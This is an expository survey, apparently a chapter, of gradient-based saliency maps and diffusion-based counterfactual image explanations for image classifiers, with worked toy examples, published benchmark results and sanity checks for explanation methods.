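Nobody has the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, so the researchers measured alignment indirectly. They compared each network's gradient with the score (the gradient of the log-density of images), which they estimated with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They used a separate network to measure how similar the two looked. The score includes distractors, which an aligned gradient should ignore according to the theory, so this comparison tests closeness to the data better than closeness to the signal.

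A smaller experiment tested the signal directly by placing a letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit. The letter was the same for every class, so it was a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much greater for a robust network.

### Logits as a model of the data

The comparison with the score also fits an earlier explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look orderly at all, given that adding one function to every logit can change them without affecting the classification. Their answer is to read each logit as an unnormalised log-density:

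p(x, class i) = exp(logit i) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all images and classes sum to one. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the ordinary softmax, because Z cancels. If all classes are equally common, log p(x|i) equals logit i plus a constant, so the gradient of a logit is the gradient of a log-density. Following it leads to images that are more typical of the class under the network's implicit density model.

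Softmax makes this reading possible for any classifier, but the implicit density could be nothing like the real distribution of images. The hypothesis is that maps look orderly to the extent that the two agree. To vary the agreement, Srinivas and Fleuret used score matching, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

average of (trace of H + ½·|g|²)

Here g is the gradient of the logit for the labelled class and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The first term makes the logit fall away on all sides of each training image, and the second makes it nearly flat at the image itself. Together they put real images near the peaks of the implicit density. Computing H for a large network takes too long, so its trace was estimated from how much the logit changes when noise is added. An opposite penalty, anti-score-matching, favoured a larger trace and so made the density worse.

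Researchers trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, then generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of a class's logit. They tested whether a separate classifier could recognise the intended class in these images.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |
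| score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

None of the generated images were realistic, but score matching and the gradient penalty made them smoother and the gradient maps clearer. The network trained with anti-score-matching had the noisiest maps but classified more accurately than the score-matched one, so better classification alone does not explain the clearer maps.

The gradient penalty complicates the interpretation because it did better than score matching without explicitly fitting a density. It is also one of the penalties that later made networks off-manifold robust. The results are compatible with both explanations, which may describe the same change in the network. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its density model was poor in at least one respect. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce any agreement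 with the data.

If the hypothesis is right, a clear logit gradient may describe what images of a class look like more than how the network tells that class from others. One of their experiments supports this. They replaced the pixels that a gradient map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the result. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Because these maps came from other networks, they could not have recorded how the ordinary network in particular classifies images, but they could show where the object is, which was enough to do well on this test.

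Comparing the gradient map of one class's logit with the map of the margin between two classes' logits can show whether an outline bears on the choice between them. Any gradient the two logits share cancels in the margin, so an outline that appears only in the single-logit map is evidence about the images rather than about that choice.

### Whether gradients mark the features that matter

A gradient that looks like an object can still be a poor guide to the pixels that identify the object. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. Their measure, DiffROAR, has four steps.

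1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with zeros elsewhere.
3. Train a new network on each copy and test it on images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

For example, if the top pixels give 70% accuracy and the bottom pixels give 60%, DiffROAR is 10 points. Random rankings give zero on average, and a negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

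Ordinary fully connected networks had a positive result on photographs of house numbers but a result no better than random on small pictures of clothing. Ordinary convolutional networks had negative results on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks had mostly positive results on all four data sets, and training against larger perturbations increased the values.

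Since a retrained network may rely on different pixels from the original, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant region is known. Each image has two square blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. Both ordinary and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

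Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and not the pattern, as the hypothesis predicts.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, whichever one holds the signal. They proved that, for a network with one very wide hidden layer, at least one classifier with the largest possible safety margin behaves like this, with equal gradients at every position where a signal can occur and zero gradients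 elsewhere.

In that experiment, adversarial training against changes of up to 0.35 per value removed the leakage. Such changes could reduce a signal of +1 to 0.65 and set the other four positions to −0.35, which makes the sum −0.75 and flips the answer. A network could learn to prevent this by ignoring any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and counting only the excess. The perturbed signal then still contributes 0.3 and the other positions contribute nothing. At the original input, the response is flat at every position except the one with the signal, so the gradient highlights only that position.

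The leaked gradient is still a correct derivative. Changing one of the four zeros to −1 would cancel the signal and remove the evidence for the class. But this sensitivity does not show what the prediction was based on.

### Networks whose gradient points to the other class

A more drastic way to get meaningful gradients is to limit the slope of the network everywhere. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance that the input moves:

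|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ |x − z|

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built such networks by constraining every layer. For two classes, A with y = 1 and B with y = −1, training minimises

average f over B − average f over A + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f)

The first two terms push the classes' scores as far apart as the slope limit allows, and the last term penalises images whose scores are on the wrong side of the boundary or within m of it.

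This loss is linked to optimal transport, the problem of pairing the images of one class with those of another so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of the ideal solution at an image points along the line to that image's partner. If the classes are clearly separated and m is small enough, the nearest point on the decision boundary is x − f(x)·g, so the best adversarial perturbation follows the same line.

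Dividing the small network's margin by 8.06, the length of its steepest gradient, also makes it 1-Lipschitz. At P, the rescaled margin is 0.19, which equals the distance to the nearest tie. At Q, it is 0.56, but the nearest tie is 0.63 away because the slope there is below the maximum. With ordinary rescaling, the score is therefore only a lower bound on the distance to a tie. The transport loss favours functions with the maximum slope, for which the score equals that distance.

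On digits and faces, following these gradients beyond the boundary visibly changed the images, such as by turning a 0 into a 5. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because transport between 1,000 classes is so complicated. Still, the raw gradient maps on ImageNet predicted the effect of replacing pixels with noise much better than an ordinary network's maps did, with a correlation of 0.240 compared with 0.004. They also matched the regions that people marked as important more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks did.

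The constraint lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters, and training took three to six times as long. The advantage did not extend to every method, since on ImageNet Grad-CAM had a slightly higher correlation for the ordinary network.

### Sparser maps that are not always steadier

Adversarial training is the more common remedy, but it can have a hidden drawback. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on raw gradients and Integrated Gradients. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. They measured stability with Relative Output Stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output (lower is better), and faithfulness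 with a pixel-removal test called ROAD (higher is better). The table gives the results for raw gradients.

| Data set and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing pictures: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
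| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened their output stability, which measures how much a map changes relative to the network's output. In another test, it made the maps of clean and noisy copies of an image more alike. Both findings can hold because a robust network's output barely changes when its input changes slightly, so even a modest change in the map can be large by comparison.

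Bhusal and colleagues give a reason why robust outputs need not have steady gradients. For a single unit f(x) = H(w·x), moving the input from x to x′ changes the gradient by at most

(largest |H″|) · |w|² · |x′ − x|

The bound depends on how sharply the function bends, whereas adversarial training mainly limits how much its output changes. The activations after the first block of layers were therefore blurred during adversarial training. This recovered more than half of the lost output stability on the clothing pictures but almost none on CIFAR-10.

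They also showed maps from these two data sets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with added smoothing. But the measured faithfulness of the raw gradient maps hardly changed.

### When the weights have to stay fixed

The clearer maps of a robust copy cannot replace those of the original network, because the copy probably uses different evidence. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) changed the texture of photographs while keeping the shapes, then measured how many of the images each network had classified correctly before the change were still classified correctly. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, the figure was 7% for the ordinary network and between 15%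 and 21% for the adversarially trained ones. It was also 7% for a deliberately undertrained network whose clean accuracy was similar to that of some robust networks. The robust networks therefore relied less on texture, so their maps of clean outlines could fail to show the ordinary network's dependence on fur or grass.

A noisy map usually describes the original network more accurately than a clearer one does. A network with noisy maps can still have learned recognisable features, since PullbackAscent produced images of ostrich necks and beaks from ordinary networks by changing only the backward pass. SmoothGrad's maps may be clearer because they are gradients of a smoothed model, and such models tend to be robust.

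Another option is to project the gradient onto the data manifold. Both versions of the small network have the same projected gradient at P, (2.8, 1.4, −2), as must any two networks that agree on all natural inputs. The projection keeps all of the gradient's information about small natural changes, but it discards the component that someone investigating adversarial perturbations needs to see, which makes up 79% of the original gradient's squared length. For photographs, an autoencoder has to estimate the manifold's tangent space, and its errors become part of the explanation.

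A separate robust network can also help make changes to an image look natural. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks for this purpose, to measure distances between images. The classifier's weights can then stay the same, but the resulting picture looks realistic partly because of the separate network.

The amount of structure in a trained model's gradients can indicate how robust the model is to adversarial attacks. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure how well the edges in an image match the edges in its gradient map. They tested the method on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, using a few unlabelled pictures and no adversarial perturbations. Within groups of comparable models, it ranked 84% of pairs in the same order of robustness as actual attacks did, compared with 50%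 expected by chance. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values without changing the values substantially reduced the agreement. Wang and colleagues have no general theory of why the alignment tracks robustness, and they present the method as a first screening before proper attacks.

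## Producing counterfactual images

The idea of a counterfactual image comes from work on explaining automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. It describes how the model's decision depends on the inputs, so it holds whether or not a higher income makes people repay.

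### One objective for two purposes

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for the changed input x′ as

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here d measures how far x′ is from the original x, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y, and λ sets their relative weight. He credits the formula to Wachter and colleagues and to early work on adversarial perturbations.

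The small network shows why the same formula can produce both adversarial perturbations and counterfactual images. Let d be the squared Euclidean length of the change, and let d′ be the squared difference between the margin and a target of −0.5, which would make the answer B. Starting from P, the best x′ for λ = 0.01 has a margin of 0.71, so the answer is still A. For λ = 1, the margin is −0.47, so the answer is B. Both changes point exactly opposite to the gradient, as the Euclidean adversarial step does, and nothing in the formula favours a change that a person would find informative.

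A different distance measure d could help, but the usual one for tabular data does not suit images. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) follows Wachter and colleagues in dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, so that a change in income is comparable with a change in age. Pixels already share a scale, and in a collection of handwritten digits many border pixels are almost always black, so their median absolute deviation would be zero. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of visible change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes thousands of values with no visible effect, while adding a smile may change only a few hundred.

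### Misclassification, meaning or realism

Like the formula, the algorithms do not reliably separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, so a method's name is little guide to which it has produced. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares popular methods of both kinds and identifies conditions under which they are equivalent. It also derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions and checks the bounds on several real data sets.

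Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by two properties. The model must misclassify an adversarial example, meaning that its answer differs from the true label, whereas a counterfactual only needs a different answer from the original input. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example can be further away. In his loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. The adversarial change is to claim two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check.

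The example also shows that the same change can serve both purposes. The false claim about pets gives the applicant no honest way to get a loan, but the bank's engineers could learn from it that their model rewards pet ownership, which they would want to know. Similarly, suppose an image classifier changes its output from "doctor" to "nurse" when an edit lengthens the person's hair. The edited photograph can be realistic and as close as possible to the original. The new output is wrong, so the edit meets Freiesleben's condition of misclassification, but it also explains the classifier very well.

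Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changed quantities mean. A pixel's brightness, unlike an applicant's income, means almost nothing to the person reading the explanation. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the hidden layers. This identifies the difficulty correctly, but an image can also convey meaning without anyone naming a hidden unit, if the changed pixels together form something recognisable.

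Most work on images therefore adds realism as a third requirement. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, ask that a counterfactual be valid (the prediction changes), close to the original and plausible, which they interpret technically as lying within the data manifold. In the small network, if natural inputs again keep x2 at half of x1, the requirement changes the route from P to the tie:

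| Route | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | Change in x3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial step | −0.138 | +0.115 | +0.046 | 0.186 |
| along the projected gradient | −0.304 | −0.152 | +0.217 | 0.404 |

The adversarial step ends closer to the original input, but it is unrealistic because it breaks the relation between x1 and x2. We can't use misclassification to choose between the steps, because we have no true label for either end point. In photographs, a realistic change that makes the image look like another class usually changes the true label too, since a realistic picture of a zebra is correctly labelled "zebra". In cases like the doctor's hair, however, the changed image is realistic but its true label stays the same, so a method that required a new true label would miss them.

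### Perceptual penalties and latent codes

The simplest way to encourage realism without touching the classifier is a perceptual loss, which compares the activations φ of a separate, fixed network on the two images:

d(x, x′) = |φ(x) − φ(x′)|²

The penalty is large for static that changes φ and small for slight shifts and lighting changes that don't affect φ. But it measures similarity to the original image rather than realism in general, and it doesn't penalize static that affects the explained classifier without affecting φ. Later methods use a perceptual loss as one term among several.

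A stricter approach searches only among images that a generative model can produce. A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image G(z), and the search changes the code instead of the pixels. If J is the Jacobian of G and g is the classifier's input gradient, the chain rule gives

gradient with respect to z = Jᵀg

A step against the gradient with respect to the generator's input code, Jᵀg, changes the image by approximately −J·Jᵀg, where J is the generator's Jacobian and g is the gradient with respect to the image. This removes any part of g that the generator cannot express. Diffeomorphic counterfactuals use a generator that is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so every image has exactly one code to start from. With other generators, one must first find a code that reproduces the photograph, and any differences between the reproduction and the original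 can look like part of the explanation.

For the small network, the generator G(z1, z2) = (z1, z1/2, z2) produces exactly the natural inputs. Moving against the latent gradient from P to the tie changes the input by (−0.323, −0.162, +0.185), which is close to the projected route. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 gives G(z1, z2) = (10·z1, 5·z1, z2). This generator can produce the same inputs and the classifier is unchanged, but the step to the tie becomes (−0.427, −0.214, +0.002), so x3 hardly changes. Which change looks smallest therefore depends on how the generator arranges its codes, because a short distance between codes need not be a short distance between images.

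Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, search for counterfactuals with a generative adversarial network, whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The search changes a list of attributes, such as those of a face, and treats plausibility, the size of the change and the change in the classifier's output as three separate goals. It returns a set of images that trade these goals off differently, so there is no need to fix λ. This fits Wachter and colleagues' advice that several diverse counterfactuals often help more than the single closest one. Del Ser and colleagues applied the method to six classification tasks with images and three-dimensional data.

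### One guided denoising step

Most recent methods steer a diffusion model while it removes noise from an image. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, write the noisy version of an image x at step t as

z(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a(t) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. To go back one step, the denoising network estimates the mean μ and variance Σ of the slightly cleaner image z(t−1), and a program draws a sample from that distribution. Guidance shifts the mean before the draw:

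z(t−1) ~ N(μ − Σ · gradient of L, Σ)

The loss L is low when the classifier gives the desired answer, and the program computes the gradient of L with respect to z(t). Suppose that, for one pixel, μ is 0.50, Σ is 0.01 and the gradient is −8. The program moves the mean to 0.58 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. As the image becomes less noisy, Σ shrinks, so the same gradient moves the image less.

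Bayes' rule explains why adding the two influences makes sense. Oueslati and colleagues write it with gradients:

gradient of log p(x|y) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y|x)

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and points towards more typical images. The second points towards images that the classifier assigns to class y. To produce a counterfactual, the process starts from a partly noised copy of the original photograph instead of pure noise. Guo and colleagues use a schedule of 200 steps and start at step 60. Starting from a noisier image allows larger changes but loses more of the original.

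### Getting a usable gradient from a noisy image

The formula requires the classifier's gradient at z(t). An ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs, so its response to a heavily noised one means little. Retraining it on noisy images would change the network being explained. The main methods avoid this problem in different ways.

DiME, the first method to use diffusion for this purpose, denoises a copy of z(t) all the way to a clean image at every step. It evaluates the classifier on the clean copy, with the loss

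L = λc · (classification loss) + λp · (perceptual loss) + λ1 · (sum of absolute pixel differences)

and divides the resulting gradient by √a(t) to apply it to the noisy image. The weights λp and λ1 are 30 and 0.05, and λc takes the values 8, 10 and 15 in the search for an image that changes the prediction. The repeated denoising is slow. Starting at step 60, the clean copies alone need 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, which agrees with the figure of about 1,800 that Oueslati and colleagues give.

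FastDiME replaces the inner loop with a single estimate. If the network predicts that z(t) contains the noise ε̂, the clean image should be approximately

x̂ = (z(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · ε̂) / √a(t)

With a(t) = 0.64, a pixel value of 0.70 and predicted noise of 0.50, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.30)/0.8 = 0.50. It is fast to compute, but at high noise levels many clean images are compatible with z(t), so a single estimate tends to be blurred.

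DVCE runs through the denoising steps only once and penalizes distance from the original image. To explain an ordinary classifier, it uses the gradient of a robust helper model, projected onto a cone of all directions within a fixed angle of the classifier's own gradient. If the helper's gradient lies outside the cone, DVCE replaces it with the nearest vector inside, so a small step still raises the classifier's score for the target class.

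ACE turns an adversarial perturbation into a counterfactual image in two stages. It first optimises the perturbation against the classifier while a diffusion model regularises the result, which pushes the change towards something meaningful. It then marks the region that changed and confines the final edit to that region.

### Masks, a fixed noise level and conflicting directions

MaskDiME uses the fast one-step estimate but limits where the image may change. At each step, it builds a mask from the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, taking the top 5% for smiles or the top 10% for the other tasks, and adds a small border. Outside this mask, the noisy image matches a noised copy of the original. A second, smaller mask controls which changes enter the clean image that the classifier receives.

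Guo and colleagues' comparisons on smiles show why the parts are needed. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations of a standard network on two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The one-step estimate alone changed the classification of only 55.2% of the images and gave an FID of 95.76. Multiplying the gradient by eight changed the classification every time but left visible artefacts and an FID of 15.94. Adding the masks lowered the FID to 0.71 and kept the success rate at 100%.

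In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) mix 60% of the image with 40% noise and repeatedly adjust this noisy image at the same noise level, instead of moving through several levels. A separately trained network turns the noisy image into a clean one in one step, and backpropagation through that network carries the classifier's gradient back to the noisy image. Once a region becomes editable, it stays editable, so that a half-finished change can continue. The process stops when the probability of the target class reaches 0.85, or after 15 adjustments. This stopping rule follows the original idea of the least sufficient change more closely than a fixed number of steps does. Without the rule, the FID on smiles worsened from 1.98 to 3.47, although the classifier's answer changed equally often.

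In *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the search takes place among latent codes. A flow model gives each noisy code a velocity v that leads towards a finished image, and the classifier gives it a push u towards the target class. When the two point in partly opposite directions, CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, keeps the perpendicular part and weakens the parallel one by the factor 1 − β, where

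β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

For example, let v be (1, 0) and u be (−1, 3.87). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, so β is 0.5, and the push becomes (−0.5, 3.87). At the end, CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the editable region, because encoding and decoding an image can alter its background.

In C-VCE, Oueslati and colleagues train a diffusion model with a built-in layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and edit an image by switching a concept on or off. An external classifier helps determine where the image may change, but the concept layer determines what the change is. C-VCE therefore does not follow a given classifier's gradient to a new answer, so its images are weaker evidence about that classifier.

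### Flip rates, realism, closeness and cost

The flip rate is the share of images that change the classifier's answer. Besides flip rate and FID, studies of faces report how similar the person looks before and after the edit, as measured by a face recognition network, and how many attributes other than the intended one changed, such as glasses or hair colour. The table gives results for changing smiles in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and for turning sorrel horses into zebras and back in ImageNet photographs. RCSB, an earlier method, restricts its edits to a fixed region.

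| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: FID | Smile: face similarity | Smile: other attributes changed | Zebra: flip rate | Zebra: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0% | 222.9 |
| ACE (absolute distance) | 95.0% | 3.21 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 47.0% | 84.5 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 94.7% | 8.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 99.7% | 32.5 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 0.93 | 1.22 | not reported | not reported |
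| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 99.9% | 24.3 |

The older methods nearly always changed a smile successfully, but on horses and zebras DiME failed completely and DVCE reached 57.8%. DVCE reached at least 98.5% on two pairs of cats. Guo and colleagues say ImageNet is difficult because its classes differ greatly and the classifier depends strongly on context. They also warn that noisy gradients on such data can put MaskDiME's mask in the wrong place.

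On street scenes from BDD100K, where the classifier chooses between driving forward and slowing down, MaskDiME had a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 3.19. ACE had a flip rate of 99.9% and produced more realistic images, with an FID of 1.02. On BDD-OIA, a related collection, MaskDiME's FID was 5.43 and ACE's was 2.09. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to remove pacemakers, FiRe had a flip rate of 100% and an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME and 51.7 for DiME.

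A different test compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on latent codes. C-VCE changed the pixels less, with an average absolute difference of 0.0156 versus 0.0227, but its flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9% versus 99.8%. A face detector failed on 2.44% of the C-VCE images and 3.84% of the DVCE images.

Counterfactual images now take much less time to produce. MaskDiME runs more than 30 times faster than DiME. FiRe makes 1,000 small portraits in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME, but it first needs a generator trained for each data set, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four GPUs. CLEAR uses existing generators and runs 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME on larger portraits. The ratios for FiRe and CLEAR come from different tests, so they cannot be used to determine which of the two is faster.

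The rankings warrant caution because one research group at the Technical University of Denmark produced MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR, and many of the figures for older methods come from earlier papers rather than new runs. FID also favors methods that change little of an image. Most pixels in an edited portrait are copied from the original, so the edited and original sets look alike even if the edit is poor. A common correction is to edit one half of a data set and compare it with the other half. On this measure the scores for smiles are much closer together, at 20.2 for ACE, 18.1 for MaskDiME, 17.9 for FiRe and 17.4 for CLEAR.

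A more basic problem is that an invisible adversarial perturbation would probably do well on all the scores in the table, because it changes the network's answer, hardly alters the face and leaves the picture looking like a photograph. High scores therefore do not guarantee that the visible part of an edit caused the new answer. Even when an edit adds a smile, faint static hidden in the same pixels could have changed the answer.

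### The generator's share of the change

The main objection to these methods is that the image reflects patterns in the generator's training data as well as the features the classifier uses. A generator trained on many smiling faces may raise the cheeks and narrow the eyes whenever it changes the mouth, so a viewer cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the eyes.

For example, on the realistic route from P to the tie in the small network, the change in x1 lowers the margin by 1.83, the change in x3 lowers it by 0.43, and the change in x2 raises it by 0.76. The explanation shows x2 falling only because natural inputs keep it at half of x1, even though the fall works against the switch to class B. Someone who read the changed input as a list of what moved the network toward class B would wrongly conclude that lowering x2 helped.

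C-VCE shows how strong this influence can be in portraits. When Oueslati and colleagues switched on the concept "male", the model kept long hair, since some men in the training pictures have long hair, but it removed makeup. They attribute this to correlations in the data. The model could therefore remove makeup even if the classifier under study did not use makeup in its decision.

The generator can also prevent a requested change from appearing. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The latent version of DVCE had a flip rate of 74.8%, but its beards looked pasted on. C-VCE had a flip rate of 1.3% and left the faces largely unchanged. The researchers consider this a strength because the model stays close to the data. It is a serious weakness for anyone checking how a classifier treats unusual faces, because the method won't produce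 the images they need. Since C-VCE steers with its own concept layer, the experiment does not show how often a generator blocks changes guided by a given classifier.

CLEAR provides some evidence on that point. Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier's push often conflicted with the generator's direction in all five of their tasks, and more often towards the end of the process. Removing all of the opposing part of the push lowered the flip rate on smiles from 99.6% to 95.6%, so that part contained information that helped change the classifier's decision. Keeping all of it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47 and the number of changes to other attributes from 1.30 to 2.16. CLEAR keeps between 83% and 89% of it on average, which is a sensible compromise for making pictures but discards some of the classifier's evidence for the sake of appearance. A conflict does not always mean that the classifier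 is pushing towards something unrealistic, because the generator's direction at any moment is only its current path from noise to an image.

Masks add a further assumption. MaskDiME forbids changes far from the pixels with large gradients, so its edits stay near them. Guo and colleagues point out that the edits agree with a SmoothGrad map of the same classifier, but the mask itself produces much of this agreement. An edit confined to the area around the mouth is therefore not independent evidence that the classifier relies only on the mouth.

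### Ways to separate the classifier from the generator

One control is to change the classifier and keep everything else the same, including the generator, the photograph, the random noise and the settings. Any difference between the resulting images must then come from the classifiers. *DiG-IN*, a 2024 method by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, uses diffusion guidance to find such differences. If one classifier's counterfactuals remove makeup and another's do not, the generator's biases alone cannot explain it. However, two classifiers that agree on all realistic images should produce the same counterfactuals even if they respond very differently to adversarial perturbations, so the comparison would miss that difference. It can also miss a difference if the generator fails to make the same change for both classifiers.

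An easier check is to repeat the process with different random noise. A detail that appears in only some of the successful images was not necessary for the new answer. On a measure of how much images vary between five runs, DiME scored 0.214, MaskDiME 0.040 and ACE 0.017. Guo and colleagues argue that much of DiME's variation is irrelevant changes to the background. But a detail that appears in every run may still be unnecessary, because the generator can make the same unneeded change each time.

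One can also undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier again. In the small network, putting x2 back to 0.5 moves the margin from 0 to −0.76, further into class B, so the fall in x2 was not a reason for the switch. In a portrait, one could restore the makeup and keep the new mouth. Such a result needs careful interpretation, because the mixed picture may be unrealistic and the classifier may respond to the seam between the two parts.

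Planted shortcuts allow a stricter test because the researcher knows which feature the counterfactuals should change. A researcher could add a small mark to the training photographs of one class, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether the counterfactuals add or remove it. The mark should appear equally often in both classes in the generator's training images, or the generator might learn to link the mark to the class by itself. Counterfactuals for a second classifier, trained without the shortcut, should leave the mark unchanged. The pacemaker experiment on chest X-rays is a weaker version of this test. It shows that FiRe can remove a cue the researchers already knew about, but not that a user would discover an unknown one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual images generally have no known correct answers to be checked against.

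DVCE's cone projection addresses a different risk, that an ordinary classifier's gradient will add static instead of visible features. Suppose the classifier's gradient at P is (6, −5, −2) and a robust helper model's gradient is (2.8, 1.4, −2), at an angle of 63 degrees to it. If the cone around the classifier's gradient allows 30 degrees, the vector inside it nearest to the helper's gradient is about (2.74, −0.51, −1.42). A small step along this vector still raises the classifier's margin, but the x2 entry is now only about a fifth the size of the x1 entry, compared with five sixths in the classifier's own gradient. The helper makes a recognisable picture more likely, but its gradient also influences which features change, so the finished image needs the same comparison between classifiers as one made with a generator alone. PullbackAscent, which follows a modified backward pass and uses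 neither a generator nor a helper, can provide a further comparison. An ostrich neck that also appears in its image cannot have come from a generator's prior.

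## Testing whether an explanation follows the model

Nobody can judge a saliency map's faithfulness by looking at it, so researchers change something whose effect they can predict, such as the weights, the pixels or the training data, and check whether the map is consistent with that effect. Randomising the weights is a sensible first test, because a map that ignores what the network has learned cannot explain the network, and the more laborious tests are then unnecessary.

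### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests a method by computing a map for the trained network, replacing the weights with random numbers and computing the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method fails the test, because the second network has learned nothing. The team usually replaced the weights in stages, from the output layer to the input layer, and compared the maps after each stage. They also replaced the weights of single layers, leaving the other layers as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

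In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network can only have memorised its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot reflect any relation between images and labels. For example, if a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and its maps stayed the same, the maps would not explain the diagnoses.

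Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed, no matter which layer's weights were randomized.

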